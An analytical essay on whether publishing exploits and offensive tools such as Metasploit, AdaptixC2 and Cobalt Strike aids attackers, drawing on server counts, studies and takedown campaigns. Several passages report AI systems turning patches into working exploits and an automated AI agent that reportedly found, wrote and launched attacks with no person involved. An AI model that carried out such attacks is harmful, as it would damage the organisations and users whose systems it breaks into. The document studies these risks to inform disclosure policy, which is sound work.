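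Exploit writers who take pride in their work finish their exploits properly, which also makes the exploits more useful to criminals. Al Alsadi and colleagues call this motivational ambivalence. Some exploit writers eased their discomfort by comparing an exploit to a knife, which can feed a family or kill somebody. The comparison was less comforting to an interviewee whose team had written a full exploit that ended up in the wrong hands. He said several organisations were affected, and he distanced himself from the work afterwards.

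### What publication adds when AI can start from the patch

Anyone can work out what a patch fixed by comparing the old version of the program with the new one. One of the 16 authors described doing this routinely. Turning a patch into a working exploit used to take experienced engineers days, which gave users time to install it. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, a researcher named Anand took several security patches for the web framework React and had a working exploit 30 minutes later with a language model's help.

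Attackers have automated the process as well. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a system it calls "exploit_agent" in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). According to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), the system monitors widely used software for patches, infers what each patch fixed, drafts an exploit and launches it, with no person involved. Judging by stolen data, the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. Google believes this was the first attack that AI ran from start to finish.

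Exploit_agent doesn't depend on researchers publishing anything, so premise 1, that attackers have the capability anyway, looks true for whoever runs it. It is much less clear how many attackers are in that position. In Rapid7's third-quarter figures, only 8% of threat reports mentioned AI as a working part of an attack, and people still chose the targets in the documented cases. Christiaan Beek, who runs the firm's intelligence work, told Pogorelec that AI had caused an explosion in the discovery of flaws but not in their exploitation. Google's finding, which came three weeks later, shows that full automation is possible, but not that it is common.

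Google's own count of exploited vulnerabilities did rise, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, according to *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news story about the company's September report. Google's researchers attributed the increase mainly to the rapid use of flaws that vendors had already patched, and thought that attackers might be using AI to analyse patches, announcements and published proofs of concept. New vulnerability disclosures roughly doubled over the same eight months, to more than 10,000 a month. Otto reports from the November findings that zero-days, which have no patch to study, also rose to 22 in August, double the monthly rate earlier in the year.

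The best recent test of whether working exploit code is still scarce came in October 2026, with two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites. The security firm Wiz found the first flaw with AI tools on 19 August and reported both on 24 August, according to a timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces. The patch came out on 21 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon later found attempted attacks going back to 17 October, so somebody knew about the flaws before the public did.

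Otto reported that hundreds of supposed exploits were circulating within days of the patch, most of them broken and probably written by AI. Dozens of experts told Greig (2026) on 23 October that no attack had succeeded and that most of the public code worked only in ideal laboratory conditions (*Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). Sophos, a security company, reported a successful attack and then retracted the claim. *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) reported the first confirmed successes on 27 October.

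GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted attacks on a network of decoy machines. By the evening of 28 October it had recorded 209,276 attempts from 414 addresses, and two successes, both from the same address. The low success rate makes the exploits look worse than they were, because an attack can succeed only on a decoy that is actually vulnerable. Still, whoever controlled the other addresses apparently lacked working code. A reliable exploit from the people who found the flaws might have given it to them.

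AI may therefore have raised the value of good published code even while reducing the need for code in general. A tested exploit from a reputable researcher saves an attacker from sorting through hundreds of broken ones. AI agents can use published code too. Unit 42, a threat-research team, recovered a session from May 2026 in which an attacker's agent began its attack on a known flaw by downloading a public proof of concept from GitHub. The agent could presumably have tried to write its own exploit, but copying was easier.

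Mosk, by contrast, found no significant rise in exploitation where more code was published. Together with the PHP case, this suggests that the quantity of published code now matters less than whether any of it works, but one incident and a rather imprecise estimate are too little evidence to be sure.

### Embargoes

The argument over exploit code released before a patch is about secrecy. Vendors and researchers often agree on an *embargo*, a period in which everyone who knows about a flaw keeps it secret while the vendor prepares a fix. Embargoes have always been awkward for open-source projects, which usually write and discuss their code in public.

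Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, thinks AI is making such embargoes unworkable. He shared a security fix for discussion and saw probes for the flaw on his website within about ten minutes (Willison, 2026). Discussion normally takes a few days, and a release within a week or two used to be reasonable. His own AI agents could also find the exploit when he told them only roughly what it was about. He concludes that the rumour of a flaw seems to be enough to find an exploit (quoted in Schneier, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, 2026). He wants open-source projects to develop and release patches faster (InfoQ, *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure*, 2026).

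This is one maintainer's experience, and it involved probes rather than successful break-ins, but others have had similar trouble. In May 2026 somebody noticed a fix for a serious Linux flaw in the public code, worked out what it was for, and published a working exploit five days before the embargo was due to end. Jericho (2026) points out in *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* that this person had no inside information. In late April, the maintainer Jeremy Stanley had written on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) that he was tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as trivially easy for others to find, and to give up on embargoes for such flaws. According to a later message on the list, maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several internet name servers seemed to agree.

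If Stanley is right, keeping a flaw secret for 90 days mostly hides it from the people who could protect themselves. According to The Decoder, Anand similarly asks how many other people have found a flaw and kept quiet if ten honest researchers find it with AI.

This is a better argument for telling users sooner and shipping patches faster than for publishing a working exploit before the patch exists. Madhavapeddy's agents needed a rough idea of the flaw, and the Linux exploit's author needed the fix, but both still had to produce a working exploit. The PHP attackers had the patch, a week and probably a great deal of AI help, and nearly all of them failed. A vendor can announce a flaw and release its patch on the same day without giving those attackers the working exploit they lacked.

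## Metasploit and other free frameworks in attackers' hands

Most of the people attacking PHP websites in October 2026 had exploit code that didn't work. HD Moore had a similar problem in 2003, while on a small consulting firm's penetration-testing team, and wrote Metasploit to solve it. Metasploit is a collection of repaired exploits that anyone can run in the same way. Criminals who download it benefit from that work too, so it is a good case for comparing the premise that attackers have the capability anyway with the premise that free tools reduce the cost and skill they need.

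### From eleven exploits to a thousand

In *Metasploit and Money*, Moore (2010) recalls that his team depended on a huge collection of open-source and "somewhat-underground" tools. The team tried three times to organize its exploits. His managers told him there was no time for a development project, so he started one in his spare time. It began as a game in which the target network was the map and the exploits were the weapons.

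After six months he had concluded that almost all public exploit code had the same defects. Authors often wrote it for one particular setup and left out what others would need to know to adapt it, so he called the typical proof of concept "useless in a professional environment".

Metasploit 1.0 came out in October 2003 with 11 exploits, and the common response was that Moore should drop the project. One critic, who had sent an especially nasty email about the code, became the second developer. When version 2.0 followed in April 2004 with 19 exploits, experienced exploit writers dismissed it as a wrapper around other people's work, although the developers had rewritten all 19 from scratch. Core developers later rewrote large parts of outside contributions too, but let the contributors keep the credit.

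An unskilled attacker would struggle to do this editing. In *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, participants who followed the published material reproduced only 28% of the flaws. Someone who downloads a Metasploit exploit gets code that an expert has already made work and cleaned up for others to use.

Moore told The Decibel Podcast that he gave Metasploit to everybody because he thought software vendors would take security seriously only if he spread exploits as widely as possible. The vendors, he said, wanted to set the rules for disclosure, including a rule against sharing exploits. In Rapid7's *Discovering a New Path in Asset Discovery* (2019), he recalls that many people at the time considered Metasploit unsafe to use, and in a lot of cases didn't think it should be legal.

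Rapid7, a company that sold a vulnerability scanner, bought Metasploit in October 2009. Moore announced the purchase in *Metasploit Rising* (2009) and promised contributors a "huge leap ahead" in the coming months. In early 2010 he wrote that the project had done more in three months than it would otherwise have done in a year, and that all the work had gone into the public code. Rapid7 was therefore paying for improvements that criminals could also download for free.

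A Metasploit module is a single add-on, such as an exploit for one vulnerability. By December 2012 the framework contained 1,000 exploits, 562 auxiliary modules and 164 modules for use after a break-in, according to Rapid7 (2012). Developers were adding about four exploits a week, and people outside Rapid7 had written more than half of the total.

Testers use these tools mainly to find out which flaws matter. A scanner may list several hundred suspected weaknesses in a company's systems, including false alarms and flaws on machines that no intruder could reach. The tester picks one and runs the matching exploit against the company's own server. If the exploit gets in, the flaw is real and the company should fix it that week, but a failed attempt is less informative because the exploit itself may be at fault. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *HD Moore*, Rapid7 wanted Metasploit because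 its customers needed to know more than just that they had a vulnerability.

The purchase also increased the number of defenders using the tool. Moore says in Help Net Security's *Past, present and future of Metasploit* that Rapid7's backing dramatically increased the project's acceptance in companies. TechTarget's *Metasploit Review*, from about the end of 2012, gives his figures of some 65,000 downloads in a typical month and more than a million users of the update server in a year. These figures don't show how many of those users were criminals. If 1% were, Rapid7 was sending regular updates to about 10,000 criminals and about 990,000 other people.

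### HD Moore's Law

In 2011 Joshua Corman, director of security intelligence at the internet company Akamai around that time, coined "HD Moore's Law", a pun on Moore's law about computer chips. *Shattered Windows* (Rich, 2013) gives its wording as "Casual Attacker power grows at the rate of Metasploit". Corman was claiming that the two grow at the same rate, not that a casual attacker is exactly as capable as Metasploit.

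The law can't be literally right, because the number of exploits rose from 11 to 1,000 in nine years and casual attackers did not become ninety times as powerful. Most of the additional exploits are of little use to someone who already has one that works on the same target. Criminals' attack kits from roughly the same period contained at most ten to twelve exploits each, according to earlier research that Allodi, Massacci and Williams cite in a paper on attackers' costs. A new exploit for a program that millions of people run and haven't patched helps casual attackers far more than a hundred exploits for obscure programs. Rich adds that the Metasploit community sometimes turned a newly public exploit into a module within hours.

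The law makes more sense as advice to defenders. Mike Rothman, an analyst at the research firm Securosis, told TechTarget that Metasploit sets a low bar because anybody can download and use it, and that a company that can't withstand it is in trouble. He thought it had improved the defences of people who cared enough to test themselves, but had also made successful attacks easier for a lot of bad people.

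David Litchfield, a well-known vulnerability researcher, made the common argument to TechTarget that without tools like Metasploit "the bad guys would be writing their own tools anyway". But the SQL Slammer worm, which hit 75,000 systems in 2003, relied largely on a proof of concept that Litchfield had presented at the Black Hat conference. A patch was already available, and the worm's author might have been able to write it without Litchfield's code. Litchfield said the episode "shook my academic bubble" and changed his view of disclosure, though he still thought testers needed Metasploit.

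Moore argued more specifically that nearly every recent Metasploit exploit for browsers and their plug-ins had first appeared in real attacks, and that his developers had then written a clean version. If so, some attackers already had the capability. But a gang that discovers a flaw may guard it carefully, and a public version gives it to everyone else. In August 2012 Metasploit's developers added an exploit for a Java flaw before Oracle, the maker of Java, had released a patch. Attackers were already using the flaw, so the release didn't start the attacks, but it may well have led more attackers to use it.

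Moore's argument also doesn't cover flaws in servers, which make up much of what a company would want to test, and he was defending his own product. Still, his claim is a useful corrective to any count that assumes attackers used Metasploit whenever they exploited a flaw for which it has a module.

Pete Lindstrom, an analyst at Spire Security, accepted that Metasploit could reduce an individual company's risk but thought it raised the total risk to everybody, because attackers move before most organisations patch. Marcus Ranum of Tenable, another security company, had once agreed that Metasploit simply increased risk, but he came to think it also pushed system owners to improve their defences. He doubted that anyone knew enough to say which effect was larger. Rich pointed out that criminals had their own toolkits, with paid research teams and better customer support than most security products.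 Criminals with money could therefore buy what Metasploit gave away, at least in 2013, but it is harder to say what happened to those without money or skill.

### Which attackers use free tools

By 2020, free and commercial testing tools ran on a large share of the attackers' servers that researchers could detect. The security company Recorded Future collected more than 10,000 command-and-control servers that year, belonging to at least 80 malware families. Sharma reports in *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* that 1,441 of them ran Cobalt Strike and 1,122, or about 11%, ran Metasploit. Together, the two tools accounted for a quarter of the servers.

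Recorded Future's researchers attribute the tools' popularity to graphical interfaces and thorough documentation, which make them easy for even inexperienced attackers to use. That supports premise 4, because a self-taught criminal can't easily write a good manual himself. But state-sponsored spies also used the tools, and they presumably didn't need the manual. The server count is also a poor measure of how many attacks each tool made possible, since one server may control a single test machine and another several thousand compromised ones.

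Litvak's map shows in more detail which attackers use which tools. It covers 109 tools according to The Daily Swig, or 129 according to ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020). For 80 tools, Litvak looked for copied code inside malware. The other 29 were scripts, and he identified their users from security companies' reports.

Copied code is hard to spot because the same source code produces different machine code depending on the build settings. In *The OST map*, Litvak describes building each project with many combinations of settings, collecting the resulting patterns and searching for them in a database of millions of malware samples. The search found small borrowed components that company reports rarely mention. It could not detect attackers who read someone else's code and wrote their own version.

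The most widely borrowed projects were libraries that let malware run inside another program's memory, and remote access tools, which let an intruder control a computer from a distance. Both state groups and criminal gangs used this free code, and they differed mainly in how they used it. The least capable groups pasted it in without understanding it and often forgot to remove incriminating text. More capable groups, mainly criminals, customised it and fitted it into their own tools. The most capable, which Litvak associated mostly with governments, integrated it more thoroughly or used whole frameworks with some subtlety.

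Turla, a state-linked group, had been using Metasploit in the first stage of its attacks for two years. Litvak told The Daily Swig that this gave the group some anonymity. If an attack failed early, Turla could leave, and investigators would find only traces of a tool that anybody might have used. Withholding Metasploit would not have stopped Turla from breaking in, but it might have forced the group to reveal its own tools more often. That would be a real setback, though a different one from what an extortion gang with no other tools would face.

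Two exceptions in Litvak's data bear more directly on whether attackers have the capability anyway. Free tools for stealing passwords were unpopular, and Litvak thought this was because criminals could get better ones on underground forums. Withholding such a tool would therefore have made little difference to them. Attackers also seldom adopted tools with complex features that took real understanding to use, even when they were obviously powerful.

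Litvak's observation about complexity is hard to reconcile with the idea that attackers could easily write whatever they need, because somebody who can write a sophisticated tool can presumably learn to use an existing one. The simplest explanation is that many attackers lacked the skill or didn't want to make the effort. But complicated tools may also have been less well known, or suited to jobs that few criminals do. The most skilled borrowers may also have rewritten complex code so thoroughly that Litvak's search missed them.

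Litvak concluded that researchers who release offensive tools should make them complicated on purpose, or at least leave odd values in the code so that defenders can recognise it. Complexity was always a doubtful remedy, since new penetration testers would struggle with the tools too. It is probably worse advice now that attackers can ask a language model to explain a difficult tool.

### Borrowing since 2020

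The number of tools attackers can borrow has grown quickly. *Red Team Tools in the Hands of Cybercriminals and Nation States*, a 2024 study by Hilt and Zahravi for the security company Trend Micro, counted GitHub projects by the year they were created. Projects for controlling or exploring a machine after a break-in rose from 147 in 2018 to 255 in 2023. Projects for evading security software, disguising code or loading malware rose from 96 in 2012 to 1,345 in 2023.

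Many of these projects may never have worked, and Hilt and Zahravi warn that not every claim to defeat security software is true. An increase in the supply of tools is also not the same as an increase in attacks. But they list 15 free tools that state-linked attackers had used, including Metasploit and the control framework Sliver. Recorded Future had expected Sliver to spread when it reported its count of 2020's servers.

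Intezer's *Using YARA Rules to Turn Open Source Against Malware* reports that references to free offensive tools rose steadily from 2015 onwards across thousands of reports by security companies. Some of the increase could come from companies publishing more reports, or from analysts getting better at recognising the tools. Intezer attributes the trend to weak groups using free tools to fill gaps in their abilities, and strong groups using them to free up time and money for other things.

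Hilt and Zahravi write that some attackers use a public tool unchanged, some build their own code on it, and others only learn from it. Using a tool unchanged takes the least work, but supporters of release have long pointed out that security software usually recognises popular tools. Attackers then have to disguise the tool, which takes some skill, so a free download saves them less work than it might seem to.

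The benefit of free tools can be large even for attackers who can program. In early 2023, Trend Micro investigated an attack on people in the cryptocurrency business by a suspected Russian group. The group could clearly program but chose to write as little code as possible. It assembled much of its malware from free projects, removing the parts it didn't need and disguising the rest. The program that stole the victims' data was a modified version of Stealerium, which anyone could get from GitHub.

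Attackers also adopt newly published techniques. At the end of 2017, two researchers presented a method of disguising malicious programs at the Black Hat Europe conference, and other people soon posted working versions on GitHub. By April 2018, only four months later, analysts at the security company Kaspersky had found ransomware that used the method. It is hard to know whether the ransomware's developers could have implemented it from the talk alone.

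The most prominent recent case is AdaptixC2, a free framework for controlling machines after a break-in. Security Boulevard's *Threat Actors Weaponizing Open Source AdaptixC2 Tied to Russian Underworld* recounts how it spread in 2025. Unit 42 saw attackers using it in May. By August investigators had found an affiliate of the ransomware group Akira using it, and in September Unit 42 wrote that it was still finding new AdaptixC2 servers. LinuxInsider reports that the ransomware gang Fog has used it too.

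The security firm Silent Push came across AdaptixC2 while studying CountLoader, a program that ransomware criminals were using to install other malware on victims' computers. CountLoader also installed Cobalt Strike, so its operators already had an established alternative, and the release of AdaptixC2 may have changed very little for them. An Akira affiliate who lost access to AdaptixC2 could similarly have switched to Sliver or another free framework. Losing every free framework at once would have made things harder for the affiliate, but no single author controls whether that happens.

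AdaptixC2 also shows how hard it can be to tell what a tool is for. A developer using the name RalfHacker made most of the changes to its code, and he describes himself as a penetration tester, red team operator and malware developer. Silent Push linked his email addresses to a hacking forum and found a Russian-language Telegram group that advertised the tool, but said it had too little evidence to determine how far he was involved in any crime. Red teamers do write malware for their tests, and many of them write in Russian, so an outsider can't tell from such a profile whether a tool's author is honest.

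### Why capable attackers borrow

Early in Metasploit's history, a security company that Moore calls "Boondock Corporation" started selling an exploit tool with almost the same list of exploits as Metasploit 2. Moore and his colleagues eventually concluded that the company had based its code on theirs. Metasploit's licence allowed this, so they changed it. Since the company sold exploits, it could presumably have written some itself, but starting from Metasploit was less work.

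Allodi, Massacci and Williams apply the same reasoning to criminals in *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*. They assume that writing an exploit is expensive, and that a criminal will keep using the exploits he has until he expects a new one to earn back its cost. Security people often assume instead that attackers will sooner or later exploit any flaw they can.

In their model, patches gradually reduce the number of computers that an existing exploit works on. A new exploit is worth having for the additional computers it reaches. If we ignore the model's discount for income that arrives later, those computers bring in

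extra income = N × s × r ÷ p

where N is the number of computers in the population, s is the share that only the new exploit can reach, r is the yearly income from each computer and p is the yearly rate at which patching removes them. Suppose there are a million computers, the new exploit reaches another 2% of them, each brings in a dollar a year, and patching proceeds at a rate of 2, so that the average computer stays open for six months. The extra income is 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2, or $10,000.

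Suppose a researcher publishes a working exploit that an attacker can adapt for $1,000. The effect of the release depends on how much it would have cost the attacker to write one himself.

| Attacker's own cost of writing the exploit | Nobody publishes an exploit | Somebody publishes one |
|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | Attacks and makes $4,000 | Attacks and makes $9,000 |
| $15,000 | Keeps using old exploits | Attacks and makes $9,000 |
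| Unable to write one | Keeps using old exploits | Attacks and makes $9,000 |

The attacker in the second row could write the exploit himself, so premise 1 is true of him. But he wouldn't have written it, and the new attack happens only because somebody else did. Supporters of release who say that attackers could build a tool themselves need to show that building it would have been worthwhile for them. In the first row, the release adds no attack but gives the criminal another $5,000, which he may spend on something worse.

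Allodi and colleagues tested the model on records from more than a million computers running Symantec's security software. For pairs of attacks on the same computer, they checked whether the second exploited the same vulnerability as the first. Attacks on a new vulnerability outnumbered repeats only when the two attacks were more than two years apart. Even at 1,000 days apart, the second attack used the same exploit in about 20% of cases.

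This is good evidence that mass attackers renew their exploits slowly, though some old attacks may come from worms that still spread after their creators have lost interest. The data end in 2013, and Symantec's customers were not a perfect sample of the internet. The model accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in how many computers each pair of attacks hit. It also deals with exploits aimed at huge numbers of people, whereas a ransomware gang that picks its victims individually may earn enough from one to pay for a new tool.

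The model doesn't always support withholding code. If criminals already have a reliable exploit for one version of a program, they have little reason to adopt another for the same version, because it would reach hardly any more computers. Allodi and colleagues infer that further disclosures about that version carry limited risk. In their data, attackers did overwhelmingly use one exploit per version.

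Allodi and colleagues found one exception, which weakens the reassurance. Attackers used two different flaws in Internet Explorer 7, and the public exploits for them had essentially the same code, with some parts rearranged and variables renamed. The second exploit would have taken almost no work to produce. Nobody knows whether the attackers copied the public versions, but the case suggests that criminals will pick up even a redundant exploit if it is easy enough to get, and publication makes most exploits easy to get.

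The same logic should apply to frameworks, probably with more force, because a framework takes much longer to write than a single exploit and somebody has to maintain it. Litvak told The Daily Swig that governments can put far more resources into an operation than criminals can, so gangs have a strong motive to let other people build their tools. An intelligence service may be in the first row of the table for nearly everything it wants, while a small gang is in the second or third.

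### Code that defenders have little reason to run

The discussion above covers only the attacks that a release adds. Metasploit also has many legitimate users, and if it helped even a small fraction of them fix a vulnerability before attackers exploited it, it prevented many attacks. Other public code has no such users, so no prevented attacks offset its harm.

The clearest example is Mirai, malware that hijacks internet-connected devices such as cameras and home routers and uses them to flood websites with traffic. Its author posted the source code on a hacking forum, and other criminals built their own versions from it. Analysts could study the code and write detection rules, which had some value. But companies don't test their networks by infecting their own cameras, and the owners of cheap cameras weren't going to read the source code and install a fix. The release prevented so few attacks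 that it would have done net harm even if most of the people who used Mirai could have found a substitute.

Mirai wasn't an offensive security tool, since nobody wrote it for authorised testing. That distinction is harder to draw for projects on GitHub. Hilt and Zahravi found that new projects there on the topic of "stealers", programs that collect a victim's passwords and other data, rose from 396 in 2018 to 1,767 in 2023, a much steeper increase than for tools used after a break-in. A red team may occasionally use a stealer to test whether anybody notices, but it seems unlikely that red teams needed that many new ones.

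Command-and-control frameworks such as AdaptixC2 fall somewhere between Metasploit and Mirai in their value to defenders. Red teams use them, and a bank that hires a red team can learn whether its staff would catch an intruder. But a company with forty employees and no one watching its network at night would learn nothing new from such an exercise, though it could still use a Metasploit exploit to check whether a patch worked.

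## Cobalt Strike and other restricted tools that leaked

The developers of Metasploit and AdaptixC2 made their code public. Cobalt Strike's makers sold it only to buyers they had vetted, but criminals got hold of it anyway, so it is an obvious example for anyone who argues that restriction fails. Still, the owner of a pirated product can take legal action against the pirates and can often tell a stolen copy from a customer's. Fortra, the security company that owns Cobalt Strike, has been doing both since 2023. In 2025 it reported in *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* that the number of unauthorised copies it was seeing had fallen by 80%.

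### How criminals got a vetted product

Cobalt Strike dates from 2012, and Fortra bought it in 2020, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Red teams use it to install a small program called Beacon on a computer they have broken into, then use Beacon to explore the network and move to other machines. To imitate an intruder realistically, the tool has to be hard to detect, which is also what ransomware gangs want. Cybersecurity Dive notes that security staff may struggle to tell whether Cobalt Strike is being used by criminals or by testers their own company has hired.

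Fortra vets its customers and holds them to usage restrictions and export controls, according to Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023). Criminals avoid these controls by stealing older versions of Cobalt Strike and making cracked copies. The copies spread through file-sharing sites, social media and dark-web markets, according to Fortra's Bob Erdman in ITPro's *Cobalt Strike abusers have been dealt a hammer blow*. Some of the source code has also leaked. Fortra has changed Cobalt Strike to block the methods that worked on earlier versions, and Microsoft describes the copies criminals use as "legacy" copies.

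Vetting customers can't do much about theft, because attackers need only one stolen copy. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 honest customers, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing its copy in a given year. The chance that at least one copy leaks is about 63% in the first year and more than 99% over five years. With only 20 customers, it is 2% in the first year and about 10% over five. A popular commercial tool will probably leak even if the vendor never sells to a criminal, while a tool that a few firms share may stay private for a long time.

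### The damage

In 2021, hackers tricked an employee of Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive, with a phishing email and a malicious spreadsheet. They then spent weeks moving from hospital to hospital using a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike. By the time they demanded a ransom, they had hijacked more than 80% of the IT system, and an organisation of over 100,000 people had to go offline, according to Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives*. Attackers also used Cobalt Strike against the government of Costa Rica in 2022.

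Microsoft estimated in 2023 that hackers had used cracked copies of Cobalt Strike to try to infect roughly 1.5 million devices in two years. Presumably fewer were infected. Microsoft also linked more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries to the kinds of ransomware that criminals spread with cracked copies. Some of those attacks may not have involved Cobalt Strike, since a gang can spread the same ransomware by other means.

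The gangs had alternatives such as Metasploit, which was free, yet Recorded Future found more servers running Cobalt Strike than Metasploit in 2020. Criminals who pirate an old commercial program when they could download a free one probably find the commercial one better. Recorded Future's *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) lists Cobalt Strike's flexibility and attackers' familiarity with it among the reasons for its popularity. Some of the harm therefore probably depended on the leak, but it is impossible to say whether the Irish attackers would have failed with another tool.

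Microsoft also saw groups working for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran using cracked copies. These groups probably depended less on the leak. They may have valued Cobalt Strike mainly because so many other people used it, which also seems to be why Turla valued Metasploit.

### The campaign against cracked copies

In 2022 Google published rules for detecting illicit versions of Cobalt Strike. Criminals mostly have old copies, so a rule that recognises a particular old version can flag them without flagging testers who have the current one. This doesn't work for a free framework, because criminals and testers download the same file.

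On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York authorised Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that shares threat information among healthcare organisations, to disrupt the criminals' servers. The order let them notify internet providers and national response teams, which would help take the servers offline and cut the criminals off from infected computers. The case included copyright claims because criminals had altered and misused both Fortra's and Microsoft's code.

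Microsoft had been bringing civil cases against malware since 2008, usually targeting the servers behind one malware family. But many unrelated gangs used Cobalt Strike, so action against it could affect all of them. Microsoft still expected the criminals to try to revive their operations.

The partners later seized more than 200 internet domains. Erdman told Cybersecurity Dive that these were "generally under U.S. jurisdiction", because the seizures went through American courts. For servers elsewhere, the partners depended on hosting companies and foreign police.

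The largest police contribution came in July 2024 with Operation Morpheus, which concluded a three-year investigation led by Britain's National Crime Agency. Police flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and the providers took down 593 of them (86%). Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and the United States took part, and Europol coordinated the work.

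Fortra published its 80% figure in March 2025. It also reported that the average time between detecting an unauthorised server and getting it taken down had fallen to under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide.

### What fell by 80%

Fortra itself measured the fall, and it gave the percentage without the underlying counts or the method. It also has an interest in showing that ransomware gangs no longer favour its product. Neither point makes the figure wrong, but news reports read more into it than Fortra had claimed. The Record's headline was about "malicious use" and ITPro's about "misuse", but Fortra had counted copies, which are a poor guide to the number of attacks.

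ITPro reports that the 80% refers to the number of copies seen on a daily basis. That number can fall even if criminals set up as many servers as before. For example, if they set up 100 servers a week and each one runs for five weeks, about 500 are running on any given day. If providers start shutting each server down after one week, the number running falls to about 100, a drop of 80%.

Fortra did speed up takedowns, so part of its 80% may have come about this way. Faster takedowns still hurt criminals. The intruders in Ireland needed weeks, so losing a server after a few days would at least have interrupted them. But Fortra measures takedown time only from when somebody detects the server, and an attack may be over by then.

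Spamhaus, which tracks malicious servers and domains, counts the servers it identifies over a half-year, so a quick takedown shouldn't reduce its totals much. The following figures for Cobalt Strike and the free framework Sliver come from Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2024, 2025 and 2026).

| Period | Cobalt Strike servers | Sliver servers | All command-and-control servers |
|---|---|---|---|
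| July–December 2023 | 5,628 | 800 | 15,226 |
| January–June 2024 | 3,348 | 665 | 14,248 |
| July–December 2024 | 3,737 | 495 | 13,720 |
| January–June 2025 | 4,107 | 1,177 | 17,258 |
| July–December 2025 | 3,451 | 1,904 | 21,425 |
| January–June 2026 | 1,110 | 3,008 | 14,952 |

Spamhaus's count of Cobalt Strike servers rose by 12% in the half-year that began with Operation Morpheus. Providers took down 593 addresses, equal to about a sixth of the servers Spamhaus found in that period, and criminals evidently replaced them. The count rose by another 10% in the half-year when Fortra announced the 80% fall.

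An early drop in servers can't reconcile the two sets of figures. The table would not show such a drop because it starts after the court order, and Microsoft did report that infections had "plummeted" soon after the order took effect. But if 4,107 servers remained after an 80% fall, there must have been about 20,500 before it, and Spamhaus found only 16,796 command-and-control servers of all kinds in the first half of 2023. Unless Spamhaus became much better at finding Cobalt Strike, the number of servers that criminals set up fell by far less than 80% in those two years.

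Other trackers disagreed even about whether Cobalt Strike was becoming more or less common. Recorded Future detected 65% more Cobalt Strike servers in 2024 than in 2023, but it had also expanded its tracking, and its total for all kinds of malicious server doubled. It believes most of the testing tools it tracks are used both legitimately and maliciously, so its count probably includes some licensed red teams. Analysts at the security firm Bridewell saw a decrease in 2024, according to *2025 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (Penny, Igoe and colleagues, 2025).

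### Figures since March 2025

The large fall in Spamhaus's Cobalt Strike count came in the first half of 2026, when it dropped by 68% to 1,110. That was 80% below its late 2023 level, the same decline Fortra had reported more than a year earlier.

Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) reports a slight decline in Cobalt Strike detections during 2025. The tool's share of the testing-tool servers the company found fell from about two thirds to just over half, partly because it had started tracking more tools.

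Beacon also became less common in actual break-ins. It was the malware Mandiant's investigators encountered most often for five years in a row, but it fell to fourth place in 2025, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that it had once turned up in more than a quarter of investigations. Some of the fall in rank could be due to a single large campaign pushing other malware down the list, since the most common malware in 2025 was a downloader that Mandiant links to one suspected criminal group. Still, the ranking and the server counts together make it fairly likely that criminals now use Cobalt Strike less than they did in 2023.

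It is harder to say how much of this the campaign caused. Spamhaus leaves open whether the fall in 2026 came from disruption, a change in attackers' tactics, or both. It also found that the number of malicious servers in China fell by nearly 2,000 in the same six months, and that new ones at the hosting companies Alibaba and Tencent fell by more than 60%. If many of those servers ran Cobalt Strike, stricter hosting companies may have done more to cause the fall than American courts.

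Part of the fall may be an artifact of how servers were counted. In December 2025 the internet-scanning company Censys saw a burst of Cobalt Strike servers at hundreds of addresses, with 407 on one network on a single day. Censys' *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike* concludes that probably only three or four physical machines were behind them. If Spamhaus counted those 407 addresses separately, they made up nearly an eighth of its total for late 2025, and their disappearance would have exaggerated the fall that followed.

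### Whether attackers moved to other tools

Erdman told ITPro that attackers might switch to other control frameworks or move their servers where Fortra and the police would have more trouble reaching them. Sliver is the clearest candidate for a replacement framework. Spamhaus found six times as many Sliver servers in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2024, and Sliver overtook Cobalt Strike for first place.

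The timing only partly fits the idea that attackers replaced Cobalt Strike with Sliver. The number of Sliver servers more than doubled in the first half of 2025, but Cobalt Strike was growing then too, so attackers weren't simply swapping one for the other. In the first half of 2026, Cobalt Strike lost 2,341 servers and Sliver gained 1,104. Even if every new Sliver server belonged to someone who had given up Cobalt Strike, that would explain less than half of the loss. Sliver had also gained 727 servers in the previous half-year, so much of its growth might have happened anyway.

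The rest of the loss doesn't show up in Spamhaus's list of the 20 most common malware families. Havoc, another free framework, declined, and so did the most popular remote access tools. Attackers may have moved to programs outside the list, or to ones that Spamhaus can't yet recognise. Recorded Future saw three lesser-known tools, RedGuard, Ligolo and Supershell, grow considerably in 2025, and it added AdaptixC2 to its top 20. In its data, RedGuard overtook Sliver in a year when Spamhaus's Sliver count was rising steeply, which shows how much these rankings depend on what each company can detect.

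The combined number of Cobalt Strike, Sliver and Havoc servers fell 24%, from 5,870 in late 2025 to 4,475 in early 2026. The number of malicious servers of all kinds fell 30%. Attackers as a group therefore seem about as reliant on testing frameworks as before, and a larger share of the frameworks they use are free.

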